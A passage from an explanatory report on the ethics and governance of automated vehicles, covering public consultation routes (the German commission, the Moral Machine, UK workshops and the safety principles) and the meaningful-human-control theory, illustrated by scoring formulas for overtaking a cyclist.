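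The questions can come from the list of value assumptions. One example is "How much longer may a pedestrian wait so that a full bus arrives on time?", which engineers can't answer on technical grounds. "Do you support smarter signals?" is a poor question because almost everybody would say yes. At least one question should be whether to install the system at all.

To answer, participants need to know how each option would affect each group, and how certain those effects are. Whoever writes the briefing can steer the result, so people who disagree about the system should check the briefing before participants see it.

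The authority should also put in writing what it will do with the result. It might promise to adopt it, to adopt it within stated limits, or to answer each recommendation publicly by a set date. A public body usually can't sign away its legal duties, so the last two are more realistic. None of these promises replaces people's right to challenge the system once it is running.

### Four routes

Governments and researchers have tried several ways of settling values for automated driving. They differ in who takes part and in what the result can support.

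| Route | Example | Who took part | What it can settle | What it can't settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert commission | German ethics code, 2017 | 14 appointed members | Principles, and limits that protect minorities | How much risk or delay the public will accept |
| Mass survey | Moral Machine, from 2016 | More than 2 million website visitors | Which answers are common among respondents | Whether a common preference should become a rule |
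| Deliberative dialogue | British workshops, reported in 2026 | 84 recruited members of the public | Which reasons people hold after discussion | How many people in the country agree |
| Statutory consultation | UK Statement of Safety Principles | Organisations ministers must consult, and anyone else who replies | What interested parties dispute, before Parliament votes | Disputes between those parties |

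### Germany's ethics commission

In 2016 Germany's transport minister appointed an ethics commission chaired by Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge. Its members included lawyers, philosophers, engineers, a Catholic bishop and representatives of consumers and carmakers. The commission published 20 rules in June 2017. Under these rules, authorities should license automated driving only if it is expected to cause less harm than human driving, and protecting people comes before protecting animals or property. If a crash is unavoidable, the software must not choose between people by age, sex, or physical or mental condition.

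The code also forbids offsetting victims against one another, yet it says that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. One way to reconcile the two is to let developers design a car to lower everybody's risk before anyone knows who will be in a crash, but not let the software steer into an uninvolved bystander in an emergency to save two other people. The commission admitted that it hadn't reached consensus on every aspect of such dilemmas.

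In 2021 the German parliament wrote the ban on weighing people by personal characteristics into road traffic law. An expert commission is well suited to developing this kind of rule, because its reasoning can lead it to protect people whom a majority might be willing to sacrifice. It is much less suited to everyday trade-offs, because fourteen experts can't know how long commuters would wait to make a crossing safer, and nobody elected them to decide. Their demand for less harm overall would, on its own, allow the outcome in the invented city described earlier, where total deaths fell but more pedestrians died.

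### The Moral Machine

On the Moral Machine, a website built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, visitors saw a driverless car that couldn't stop and chose between two outcomes, such as hitting an elderly man or swerving into a girl. The scenarios varied in nine features, including the number of people, their age and whether they were crossing legally. In 2018 Edmond Awad and colleagues analysed nearly 40 million of these decisions, from 233 countries and territories, and estimated how much each feature affected visitors' choices.

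The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. The preference for the young was weaker in a cluster of mostly Asian countries, and the German code forbids acting on it. A government that treated the results as instructions would have cars discriminate by age. Respondents also spared dogs more often than criminals, which the government would have to justify.

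The respondents were self-selected, and many were young, male and university-educated. Adding more visitors of the same kind wouldn't correct that. The website also gave them no way to treat two people equally. When Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray added that option in a 2020 study, most people chose it, so some of the apparent preference for ranking lives came from the form of the question.

Stilgoe and Mladenović (2022), in *The politics of autonomous vehicles*, object to framing the ethics of self-driving cars as a choice of whom to kill. This framing treats the rules inside the vehicle as the relevant ones, although governments also regulate it from outside. They recall a technology executive telling one of them that regulation came down to "do we kill the nun or the baby?" A real car seldom has enough information about the people around it to face that choice, but many times a day it has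 to leave a cyclist some amount of room. Researchers could ask people about cyclists instead, and a survey with a representative sample would be a good way to learn how common a view is. But it would still record what people think before they have heard from anyone who disagrees.

### Workshops in Leicester, Stirling and Norfolk

Deliberative methods give people information and time to argue before asking for their view. The 150-person British dialogue described earlier used this approach to discuss broadly what self-driving cars are for. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires driverless cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. The Department for Transport's newer *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) focused on that phrase and asked members of the public what they thought of it.

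The consultancies DG Cities and Reed Mobility held six workshops, with separate groups for drivers and non-drivers in Leicester, Stirling and around Acle, a rural part of Norfolk. Participants talked about their own experience of the roads, questioned an expert, sorted driving scenarios, and chose the evidence that would convince them. They filled in surveys before and after. The journey to the venue in Norwich was part of the reason the organisers had trouble recruiting rural non-drivers, a group whose views matter in a project about transport.

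Most drivers thought that the majority of British drivers were careful and competent, but none of the non-drivers in Leicester did. A panel made up only of motorists would have missed this disagreement about what the benchmark means.

Before the workshops, 33 of 87 people (38%) called "careful and competent" a reasonable benchmark for automated vehicles. Afterwards, 61 of 84 (73%) did, with most of the change coming from people who had been unsure. However, the facilitators had shown participants a graph that placed the careful and competent driver well above the average one. People accepted the benchmark only once they understood it as this higher standard, and the researchers acknowledge that the comparison may have won support "beyond what the term alone generated".

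So the participants endorsed the benchmark as the graph presented it. The researchers therefore recommended measurable criteria, which they said must make clear that the benchmark means the standard of the very best drivers. Three months later, the government's draft described the benchmark only as higher than average and included no number. Anyone who cites the 73% in support of the draft should mention this difference.

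The workshops also produced details that a specification could use. Rural drivers wanted cars that could reverse on single-track lanes and anticipate farm machinery. Of 84 people asked which evidence of safety they would trust most, 35 chose independent certification or audits, and 16 chose real-world results such as injury data. Participants distrusted information directly from manufacturers.

### The British Statement of Safety Principles

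Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the transport secretary must prepare a statement of the principles for judging whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The principles must aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make British roads safer than they would otherwise be. Ministers can't authorise any vehicle for self-driving until the statement takes effect.

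The Act obliges the transport secretary to consult representative organisations, including some that appear to represent businesses making or operating automated vehicles, some that appear to represent road users, and some that appear to represent the cause of road safety. Ministers choose whom else to consult. The Act doesn't name disabled people or local authorities as groups to consult, and it doesn't oblige ministers to follow anybody's advice. Parliament has more control, because both Houses must approve the first statement, although a later revision takes effect after 40 days unless either House objects.

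The government consulted more widely than the Act requires. It ran a public call for evidence in 2025, commissioned the workshops, and opened a consultation on a draft in June 2026. The consultation paper, the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), describes the long debate over the standard. The Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, had offered three options: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer than the average driver. Everyone who replied wanted the vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they agreed on little else, so the commissions recommended leaving the choice to the minister. When the government of the day proposed "competent and careful", 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it.

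The draft sets the standard as equivalent to that of careful and competent drivers, though the Act would allow a higher one. It explains that phrase in ten principles, mostly about behaviour. For example, a vehicle should obey traffic law and the Highway Code, anticipate hazards, adapt to the weather, behave predictably and stay within its design limits. If a developer compares its vehicle with human drivers, those drivers should be representative of British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding.

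The department rejected a numerical target because too few automated vehicles will be on British roads for the results to be statistically meaningful, and because crash figures become available only after the decision to authorise. It rejected a higher standard because nobody had defined one that could be measured, and because going beyond a planned UN regulation would delay deployment and its expected safety benefits.

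The strength of the argument from delay depends on how long the delay is and how many years are counted. Suppose vehicles built to the lower standard start now and prevent 20 deaths a year, while stricter ones would prevent 25 but start two years later. The lower standard would have prevented more deaths in total until year ten, when both reach 200, and the stricter one would lead from then on. Ministers might do better than either policy by starting with the lower standard and raising it later, as the Act allows. The real delay is unknown, though, and companies that gain from an early start have a reason to overstate it.

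### What respondents disputed

The 2025 call for evidence received 80 responses, 65 of them from organisations, according to the summary in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026). Safety and road-user groups sent 11, insurers nine, and vehicle or technology developers seven. Disability groups and local representative groups sent none. Many respondents worried that vehicles might fail to recognise wheelchair users or guide dogs, but no disability organisation contributed its experience of the issue.

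The main dispute was over how high to set the standard. Critics said that settling for "careful and competent" meant accepting the current number of deaths and wasting the abilities of machines. Supporters thought it was a realistic balance between safety and early deployment. Some industry respondents thought any comparison with human drivers was unhelpful and preferred to rely on the safety case.

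Others complained, with reason, that "careful and competent" had no fixed meaning. One suggestion was that cars should react in less than 1.6 seconds, the time respondents said courts consider reasonable for a human driver to perceive a danger and respond. The UN's first model driver, described earlier, starts braking after 1.15 seconds. Either driver could pass as careful and competent, but at 60 km/h the slower one would travel 7.5 metres further before responding.

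Many respondents wanted companies to report near misses, since these can warn of a danger before anyone gets hurt. A number of industry respondents said such data was neither useful nor practical for judging a system. Sixty-one respondents answered a question about leaving certain principles out of the statement, and 61% of them agreed with the government's approach while 26% disagreed. Those who disagreed mostly wanted a principle on cyber security or on explaining why a vehicle acted as it did. The draft leaves both topics to other parts of the regulations.

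Of 59 respondents, 85% supported a principle on equality and fairness. In the draft it became a duty to improve road safety for all, "avoiding any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". The word "disproportionate" is itself a value assumption. The consultation paper says that overall improvement should not come at the expense of any group's safety, but the principle forbids only disproportionate increases in risk. If pedestrian deaths in a city rose from 40 to 42 while deaths in cars fell by half, the principle might allow it, although the consultation paper's statement would not.

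The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to the law firm CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. ITS UK, an industry association, supports the draft as a strong and sensible foundation in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). The Institute of the Motor Industry objects that the draft sets no competence requirements for the people who repair and recalibrate the vehicles, Salisbury (2026) reports in *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules*. The statement was still a draft when MPs debated the regulation of driverless vehicles on 25 November. It has yet to pass both Houses, and the government expects the wider regulations to be in place in the second half of 2027.

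### Keeping disagreement on the record

Averages can hide disagreements as well as risks. Suppose 15 commuters score a crossing 4 out of 5 and 5 wheelchair users score it 1. The mean is 3.25, which sounds acceptable even though the crossing fails all the wheelchair users.

Recent work on urban AI tries to preserve such differences. In *The urban right to AI*, a Université de Montréal dissertation, Mushkani (2026) argues for a civic right to take part in governing the AI systems that shape public space, with transparency and a means of redress. The research is about streets and other public spaces as places where people spend time. It doesn't study driving, and nobody has shown that its methods would work for a vehicle's rules.

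In one study, 12 people rated 20 Montréal streets shown from 60 viewpoints. In another, 28 residents gave interviews and then rated and ranked street images, partly in small groups. Participants agreed more about qualities they could see in a picture than about social ones such as inclusivity. Discussion brought them closer on some criteria, but other disagreements remained.

A larger project worked with 30 community organisations over two years to collect 37,710 comparisons between images of public spaces. Mushkani used them to adjust an image generator to local preferences. In a later workshop, residents compared its pictures with those of the original model 2,100 times. They preferred the adjusted model 700 times, the original 300 times, and neither 1,100 times. The adjusted model therefore won a third of all comparisons, or 70% if the neutral answers are discarded.

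*Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (Mushkani, 2026) treats the neutral answers as evidence that a comparison has no clear winner. It proposes that a city keep a value register, a dated record that separates qualities people agree on well enough to measure from those they still contest. A standing group of residents would update the register and could recommend pausing or revising a system. The accompanying software predicts street ratings for each of six groups of residents, as well as overall scores. Its predictions for ratings not used to train it had an $R^2$ of 0.89, where 1 would be a perfect match. This suggests that software can extend the raters' judgements to more streets, but with only 12 raters it can't show that the rest of the city shares those judgements.

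For the junction in the earlier example, a register of this kind could list whether a ramp is too steep for a wheelchair as a measurable quality, and whether 80 seconds is too long to wait as a contested one, with each group's reasons. The city would still have to choose a waiting time, but the people who lost the argument could see that it had been close and would know what to raise when the rule next came up for review.

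### Objections to involving the public

None of these exercises used a representative sample of the public. The British researchers say this of their 84 participants, and 12 people can't represent Montréal. The results therefore can't support claims such as "three-quarters of the country accept the standard". This matters less when the aim is to find out which reasons exist, because a reason can be sound even if only one participant raises it. The participants are also more representative than the handful of engineers who would often make these choices instead. A city can follow the workshops with a representative survey to learn how widely people share the reasons participants raised.

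Lay people also lack expertise. In a survey described in DG Cities' *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles*, 92% of respondents underestimated how many people are killed or seriously injured on British roads each year. Their average guess was less than half the true number. Facilitators can supply the figure, but in the 2026 workshops it mainly reinforced what people already believed. Those who thought well of British drivers found the casualties proportionate to the amount of driving, while the others found the number high. More expertise wouldn't have ended that disagreement, because both sides had the facts and differed over how much harm is tolerable. Experts are still needed to predict what a rule would do.

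People might choose a rule that gets someone killed. In another British project, which the Rees Jeffreys Road Fund helped pay for and reported, workshop participants strongly suggested that self-driving vehicles must always obey the rules of the road. But a car that never crosses a solid white line may hit a child it could have steered around. When a survey asked people to choose between breaking a rule and causing an injury, they preferred to minimise harm. The workshop participants may not have had that conflict in mind. Organisers can reduce the danger by simulating a proposed rule and showing the group the results before it decides. They can also set some limits beforehand, as the British Act does with its minimum standard and German law does with its ban on weighing personal characteristics.

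The hardest criticism to answer is that participation lends legitimacy to a decision already made. Stilgoe and Mladenović describe an EU official who told an expert group not to discuss whether automation was desirable, because the main objective was to increase public trust and acceptance. In *What is civic participation in artificial intelligence?*, Sieber, Brandusescu and colleagues (2024) reviewed 121 articles and found that, with few exceptions, the writers neither challenged the status quo nor reduced the authority of experts.

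The British workshops are open to the same criticism. Parliament had fixed the phrase "careful and competent" two years earlier, and one purpose of the research was to recommend how to communicate it. In their defence, the level of the standard was still open because the Act sets only a minimum, and the draft describes the standard through behaviours, much as participants did. But the draft kept the level at that minimum.

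Before inviting anyone, an authority can publish which choices are open and what results would change its decision. This makes it easier to check whether the consultation can have any effect. For example, the authority might commit to raising a standard if most participants still found it too low after discussion. If it can't name any result that would change its decision, it is informing people rather than consulting them, and the invitation should say so.

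## Making the vehicle follow the reasons that people have

Once people have agreed how a driverless car should treat cyclists, engineers still have to turn the agreement into distances, times and weights. They have succeeded if the system's behaviour responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, a condition called tracking.

In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019) define the system to include the car, the road and its signs, the law, and road users, because a stop line reflects the intentions of the engineers who put it there. They also treat tracking as a matter of degree.

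### Near and distant reasons

A driver may steer right for several reasons at once: to leave the motorway, get home, go to bed early and do well at work the next day. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio order such reasons by proximity, meaning how closely each one influences the system's behaviour. Near reasons are usually simpler and closer in time to the behaviour, while distant ones are more general and take effect through the nearer ones. Only the order matters, so somebody on Earth who steers a rover around a crater on Mars is acting on a near reason even if the signal takes 14 minutes to arrive.

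The scale extends a 1985 model by John Michon, widely used in traffic psychology, that divides driving into three levels. Operational control is steering and braking, tactical control is manoeuvring, and strategic control is planning the trip. Michon's levels describe a single driver, so the scale adds norms and values at the far end, typically held by lawmakers or society. For a commuter stuck behind a cyclist on a road where a double line forbids overtaking, it looks like this:

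| Reason, from nearest to most distant | Michon's level | Typical holder |
|---|---|---|
| Steer left now | Operational | Driver |
| Get past the cyclist | Tactical | Driver |
| Reach the office on time | Strategic | Driver |
| Keep to your own side of a double line | None | Lawmakers, society |

If the car overtakes, it satisfies all three of the driver's reasons but violates the public one. A test that checked only whether the car did what its driver wanted would miss the violation.

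A driver's own reasons can also conflict. In the fatal 2016 crash described earlier, the car followed the driver's intention to leave the steering to it, but he also had the more distant goal of arriving alive. The car did not detect the truck, and it was not designed to pull over on detecting that he was unable to intervene. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that more automation can mean more human control if it makes a car better at following distant reasons. That seems right about this crash. However, a company could make the same claim about almost any new feature, so it should have to show which reason the car now follows better.

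Mecacci and Santoni de Sio sketch a simple rule for conflicts between near and distant reasons. The car responds to a near reason only if it doesn't conflict with a more distant one, and among the reasons that remain it responds to the nearest. In one example, Lucy is driving herself home in fog when her car swerves around a wreck she hasn't seen, because driving straight on would defeat her plan to get home safely. John reaches the same wreck on autopilot and would rather not stop. His car disables the accelerator, pulls over and tells him to get out and help. Lucy would probably be grateful, but John's car is enforcing a duty against his will. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio aren't recommending that cars do this, and they say reasonable people may disagree about which reasons a car should track.

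Their rule would keep the car behind the cyclist on the road with the double line, because a traffic law is a more distant reason than a wish to be on time. In a recent study of that case, most of the specialists who said what the car should do wanted it to overtake.

### Eighteen experts and a cyclist

The study is part of Suryana's (2026) Delft dissertation, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, which aims to turn tracking into working software. Suryana and colleagues invited 35 specialists in automated driving and interviewed 18 of them. Twelve were academics and six worked in industry, and all but one were based in the Netherlands, the United States or Britain.

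The interviewer first asked what a car should consider when planning a manoeuvre, and why. The researchers sorted the answers into 13 kinds of reason, including safety, rule compliance, efficiency, comfort, fairness and adaptation to local culture. One expert observed that Dutch cyclists keep going until a pedestrian clearly commits to crossing, while in California the same behaviour might look immoral. No new kind of reason appeared after the fourteenth interview.

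The researchers also assigned each reason to a layer of the proximity scale, which they found harder. They measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when coders agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Kappa was 0.77 between two coders for moral reasons, but only 0.11 to 0.22 for strategic reasons and 0.00 to 0.18 for operational ones. The researchers settled their differences by discussion. Because trained researchers barely agreed on where strategic and operational reasons belong, engineers shouldn't build rules that depend on a reason's exact position, though the difference between a driver's wish and a law is clear enough to use.

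The experts then watched a video in which a passenger is on the way to an important meeting when the car comes up behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed. Double yellow lines forbid overtaking, and the opposite lane is empty. Some experts predicted that the car would stay behind because its makers had programmed it to obey the law. Five described a driver taking over the controls to overtake. Only one expert, the only legal specialist, said the car should stay behind. Several said it should overtake, because a car close behind makes a cyclist anxious and a slow queue leads to frustration and risk.

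When asked to rank the people involved, 12 experts put the cyclist first and five put the road policymaker first. None put the passenger first, and ten put the passenger last. One expert refused to rank them, arguing that legal and safety duties should decide the matter.

Suryana derives three guidelines from the interviews. The vehicle should put the safety of the most vulnerable road users first. It should obey the law by default, with limited exceptions when safety can be fully maintained. Any exception must aim at the public good, and the convenience of the people in the car is not enough to justify one.

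The ranking mainly shows that experts put safety before punctuality, because the question described the cyclist as wanting a safe distance and the passenger as wanting to get to the office on time. It doesn't show that the car should overtake, since the car could also give the cyclist a safe distance by staying well back. And the experts were speaking about cyclists, who had no say in the study.

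### A layer that checks the car's behaviour

The next step was to turn reasons into numbers. Suryana gives the policymaker, the driver and the cyclist each a score between 0 and 1, where 1 means that the car's behaviour fully satisfies that person's reason. In simplified notation:

$$R_P = e^{-0.2x} \qquad R_D = e^{-0.2(t-10)} \qquad R_C = e^{-0.2(8-d)} \cdot e^{-0.2(s-5)}$$

The policymaker's score, $R_P$, depends on $x$, the number of metres the car is over the centre line. The driver's score, $R_D$, starts to fall once $t$, the seconds the car has spent within 12 metres of the cyclist, exceeds ten. The cyclist's score, $R_C$, has a part for safety and a part for comfort. The safety part falls when $d$, the car's distance from the cyclist, drops below 8 metres. The comfort part falls once $s$, the seconds the car has spent within that distance, exceeds five. Each part stays at 1 until the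 car crosses the relevant limit, and both time penalties apply only while the car is still close.

A supervisory layer calculates these scores as the car drives. If any score falls below 0.7, the layer raises an alarm that triggers the path planner to search for a new route. Normally the planner gives the far side of the line a penalty almost as high as that of a solid obstacle. After an alarm, it can lower this penalty, which makes paths across the line available.

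In a simulation without the layer, the car followed the cyclist in a stop-and-go pattern and took 35 seconds to reach its goal. With the layer, the driver's score fell below 0.7 after 11.5 seconds (the printed formula gives 11.8), and the car overtook and arrived after 18 seconds. All the scores then returned to 1. The simulation shows that engineers can add such a layer to an existing controller without redesigning it, and that the scores leave a readable record of why the car changed its plan. However, one simulated manoeuvre can't show that overtaking was right.

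In this case, the driver's impatience triggered the breach of traffic law, although the experts had ranked the passenger last and the guidelines rule out breaking the law for convenience alone. Suryana acknowledges that the software does not yet include the experts' priorities.

The formulas themselves contain value assumptions. When a car is 1.7 metres over a double line, the policymaker's satisfaction score is still 0.71, just above the 0.7 threshold, so no alarm sounds even though the law forbids crossing the line at all. The cyclist's score falls below 0.7 whenever the car comes within about 6.2 metres, so on a road 7 metres wide, every overtaking manoeuvre falls below the threshold, however much room the car leaves. The time and distance limits draw on studies of cyclists and drivers, but someone chose the 0.7 threshold and the rate at which satisfaction falls, and could have chosen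 differently.

### Scoring the possible paths

The layer raises an alarm without saying which new path is best. For that, Suryana averages each person's score over the whole of a candidate path and combines the averages:

$$S = B \times (w_P S_P + w_D S_D + w_C S_C)$$

The weights $w_P$, $w_D$ and $w_C$ add up to 1 and determine how much each person's reasons count. $B$ is a balance factor meant to discourage leaving anyone out. It equals 1 when the weights are equal and 0 when any of them is zero. The car takes the path with the highest $S$.

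Suryana tried this on four options for a vehicle behind a cyclist riding at 5 km/h: overtaking with a small, medium or large gap, or staying behind. With equal weights, the small gap scored highest and staying behind scored lowest. The large gap came out on top when the weights favoured the cyclist, and staying behind did when they favoured the policymaker.

An invented example with Suryana's formulas shows how the choice comes about. Over 20 seconds, the car can do one of three things:

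- follow 9 metres behind the cyclist
- pass with a gap of 1 metre, which puts it 0.4 metres over the line for five seconds
- pass with a gap of 2.5 metres, which puts it 1.9 metres over the line for five seconds

For simplicity, we assume the car is far from the cyclist for the other 15 seconds of each pass. The cyclist's score during the wide pass is $e^{-0.2 \times 5.5} = 0.333$ for five seconds and 1 for fifteen, which averages 0.833. If the car follows, the driver's score is 1 for the first ten seconds and averages 0.432 over the next ten, or 0.716 overall.

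| Path | Policymaker | Driver | Cyclist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow at 9 metres | 1.000 | 0.716 | 1.000 |
| Narrow pass | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.812 |
| Wide pass | 0.921 | 1.000 | 0.833 |

The weighted totals, before applying the balance factor, are:

| Weights for policymaker, driver, cyclist | Follow | Narrow pass | Wide pass | Chosen path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 0.905 | 0.931 | 0.918 | Narrow pass |
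| 5%, 45%, 50% | 0.872 | 0.905 | 0.913 | Wide pass |
| 40%, 20%, 40% | 0.943 | 0.917 | 0.902 | Follow |

The road situation is the same in every row, but the car takes a different path under each set of weights. It leaves the cyclist the least room when the weights are equal, even though equal weights look neutral.

The balance factor depends only on the weights, so it multiplies every path's score by the same number and can't change which path wins. With the policymaker's weight at 5%, it cuts all three totals by about 90%, and the car still drives 1.9 metres over the line. If anyone's weight is zero, every path scores zero and the method can't choose. (The printed formula gives about 0.40 for a split of 60%, 20% and 20%, but the dissertation reports 0.487.) A minimum score for each person would protect people better, because it would exclude some paths before the weights were applied. For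 this to work, the cyclist's formula would have to distinguish a wide pass from a dangerous one.

### When the formula follows the wrong thing

The following distance matters more than the weights. If the car follows at 7 metres instead of 9, the cyclist's score drops from 1 to 0.40, and following comes last under equal weights, as it did in Suryana's simulation. An earlier paper on the same method, *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025), describes staying behind as neglecting both the driver and the cyclist. But if the car follows at 13 metres, all three people score the maximum of 1, and following ranks first or ties for first whatever the weights.

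The driver's formula is supposed to represent saving time, but it counts only the seconds spent close behind a bicycle. A planner could therefore get a full score by staying further back for the whole trip, even though the driver is just as late at 13 metres as at 7. The software responds to something that usually accompanies the reason instead of to the reason itself, just as the image classifier recognised wolves by the snow.

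The policymaker's formula has a similar weakness. A no-passing line is meant to prevent crashes, but the formula gives the same score on a blind bend as on an empty straight. Suryana notes that the thresholds can't capture judgements about visibility in hilly terrain or about when it is safe to pass with oncoming traffic.

Engineers could improve the formulas by measuring the delay itself and how far ahead the car can see. They would still need tests in which a reason is present without the conditions that usually accompany it, such as a long delay at a comfortable distance. *CARE-Drive* (2026) offers a related method for vision-language models, which take in images and text. It uses the same cyclist case and writes human reasons into the model's instructions. It also represents circumstances such as how soon the car would meet oncoming traffic, whether anyone is behind it and how long it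 has waited. If the decision stays the same when a reason that ought to matter changes, the model isn't tracking that reason. A changed decision would be weaker evidence that the model is tracking it, since the model might respond to the wording of its instructions and still misread the road.

### What counts as a reason

*Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) points out that the word "reason" is ambiguous. A motivating reason is what moves someone to act, usually a belief together with a desire. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. If the passenger wants to overtake because the meeting starts at nine, but doesn't know that the organiser has postponed it, the passenger has a motivating reason to hurry but no normative one.

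Veluwenkamp argues that the car should track normative reasons, which are good reasons for acting. Meaningful human control borrows its account of responsibility from theories about people who can't respond to such reasons. A drug addict acts on motivating reasons, such as a craving and a belief about how to satisfy it, but can't act on the good reasons for stopping. A system that tracked only motivating reasons would therefore track the wrong kind of reason. Yet Mecacci and Santoni de Sio write mostly about intentions, plans and goals. Suryana adopts the normative definition but sorts many of the experts' answers by "motivations or intentions", and bases the driver's formula on impatience, which is a feeling.

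One could object that a car cannot look up what people really have reason to do. A company that claims to know better than its passengers may simply be overriding them, as John's car overrides him. This is a serious practical worry, but it is no reason to accept the motivating reading, because nobody wants a car to act on a passenger's mistake. A workable compromise is to treat what well-informed people say they want as evidence of their reasons, and to correct for any factual mistakes. The passenger's wish to hurry would count as evidence until the car's calendar showed the new time.

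Veluwenkamp also finds a problem with using tracking to identify who is responsible. Some supporters of the theory do this because they think whoever's reasons the car follows is in control of it. But many moral theories hold that normative reasons are the same for everyone. If preventing an injury is a reason for the driver, it is equally a reason for the designer, so the car's following that reason doesn't show which of them is in control.

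Defenders could reject those moral theories, or return to motivating reasons and find a new foundation for their account. Veluwenkamp prefers to use tracking only for how the car behaves and tracing alone for responsibility. This option gives up the least. The scores in the cyclist example were no help in deciding who should answer for a crash, and Suryana studies drivers' sense of responsibility separately, with interviews and a simulator.

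### When legitimate reasons conflict

Even with the right kind of reason, the proximity scale doesn't determine which one should take priority, because it orders reasons by how directly they influence behaviour, not by importance. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's rule gives different answers depending on how one describes the conflict. Under that rule, the law against crossing the line overrides the commuter's plan. But protecting vulnerable road users is a more general principle than any road marking, so if someone argues that being followed endangers the cyclist, the same rule lets the car cross.

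Weighted scores avoid that problem, but they allow a large gain for one person to make up for a loss to someone else. A strict ranking prevents this, but taken literally it would let a tiny gain in safety justify any amount of delay. Suryana's guidelines sensibly combine the two. Their weak point is the exceptions, which leave the developer to judge when breaking the law serves the public.

Lawmakers can sometimes remove the conflict. One of Suryana's British experts expected the car to overtake legally, because British law allows it when a cyclist is travelling below 10 mph. The cyclist in the path-scoring simulation was travelling at 5 km/h, so this exception would apply. The car could then pass without breaking a public rule, and the lawmakers who made that choice are answerable to voters. A legal exception is better than a weight in a settings file wherever the situation is common enough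 for lawmakers to foresee. Legal exceptions won't cover every emergency, such as a swerve over the line to avoid a child.

### What each way of coordinating traffic costs

The same conflict arises for a whole city, where automated cars share the streets with human drivers, cyclists and pedestrians. In *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control*, Mecacci, Calvert and Santoni de Sio (2023) examine three strategies described by the philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids and argue that each sacrifices something important.

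| Strategy | Example | Values at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Make automated cars behave like human drivers | Exceeding the speed limit where most drivers do | Safety, democracy, accountability |
| Make people behave more like automated cars | Speed limiters for drivers, wearable devices that warn pedestrians | Autonomy, dignity, freedom, justice, privacy |
| Hand difficult situations to a human driver | Returning control at a crowded junction | Safety, innovation, free time during the journey |

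A company that programs its cars to imitate human drivers by exceeding the speed limit overrules the legislature that set it. A human driver who breaks a rule to avoid a greater harm may have to justify the decision to a judge, and it is doubtful that a machine could do the same. Making people adapt to automated cars respects the law but unfairly burdens pedestrians, who never chose to have these cars on their streets. Handing control back to drivers relies on them when they are least likely to be ready.

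Mecacci and colleagues propose a fourth strategy, designing for meaningful human control, and illustrate it with a zebra crossing. They list four groups in order: pedestrians and other vulnerable road users, people in vehicles, vehicle designers, and the road authority. The system serves the first group whose reasons are compatible with the reasons of every group after it. A car therefore stops for a pedestrian who is crossing lawfully, even if its driver objects. A person who stands on the crossing just to block traffic loses that priority. The car's occupants may then sound the horn or steer carefully around the person, but the system won't let the occupants cause harm.

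They consider the objection that pedestrians always have an interest in slower cars, so people in vehicles would never get any freedom. They answer that safety isn't the only value people hold, and that the system might allow some speeding where the danger is low. Allowing speeding concedes too much. If designers allow it, they bring back the undemocratic rule-breaking that counted against imitation. If the road authority allows it, it is no longer speeding, because the authority has raised the limit.

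The proposal also depends on recognising bad intentions. Mecacci and colleagues reply that this needn't require human-level AI, because clever physical design can achieve much of what is needed. A raised crossing does slow every car, whatever its software can perceive. The reply is less convincing when the task is to tell a troublemaker from someone who is confused or frightened, and a system that mistook the second for the first would withdraw priority from the person who most needed it. A safer version would give everyone on the crossing the same protection and leave deliberate obstruction to the police.

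The fourth strategy therefore has drawbacks too, but it forces designers to write down who takes priority and when that changes, so that others can dispute it. Mecacci and colleagues acknowledge that giving pedestrians priority over people in vehicles was a normative decision that did not come from the proximity scale.

### Who chooses the people in the formula

Any car follows somebody's reasons, if only those of the company that built it, so tracking is a meaningful test only when someone has named the people and their reasons in advance. A car can then fail, as the one hanging back at 13 metres does. A company that writes its own list can make the test easy to pass, so the list should come from a public process of the kind described in the previous section, and the authority should publish it along with the formulas and weights.

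The cyclist example shows how much depends on who is on that list. Suryana scored a policymaker, a driver and a cyclist. The drivers queuing behind the car have no score, although one expert mentioned their frustration. Oncoming drivers have no score either, because the simulated road had no oncoming traffic. Adding one would take only one more formula. Without that formula, the car could gain points for leaving the cyclist more room even if that left the oncoming driver worse off.

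## Establishing who can answer for an outcome

Suppose a car scores its paths as Suryana proposed, then passes too close to a cyclist and knocks her off her bike. To establish who should answer for her injuries, we have to find someone who meets the tracing condition by understanding both the system and their own responsibility for it.

*Meaningful human control* (2021), which turns the theory into design requirements, asks that this person be in a position to have the necessary moral and technical understanding. A manager who could have read the test results but never opened them was in a position to understand them, so ignorance is no excuse. It is an excuse for people from whom the information was withheld. *Designing automated vehicle and traffic systems towards meaningful human control* (Calvert, Johnsen and George, 2024) describes the crashes of two Boeing Max airliners in 2018 and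 2019, which killed 346 people. The pilots didn't know that a new automatic control system was on board, so they couldn't fairly answer for what it did, even though they were at the controls.

### Four responsibility gaps

In 2021 Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguished four kinds of responsibility gap. If a driverless shuttle licensed by a city injured the cyclist, they might look like this:

- **Culpability:** nobody can legitimately be blamed. The engineers tested the shuttle with care, and its software did something that none of them could have foreseen.
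- **Moral accountability:** the people involved can't make sense of what happened or explain it to each other. An engineer meets the cyclist and can't tell her why the shuttle moved left.
- **Public accountability:** citizens can't get an explanation from a public body. The city approved the shuttle but has no idea how it chooses its path.
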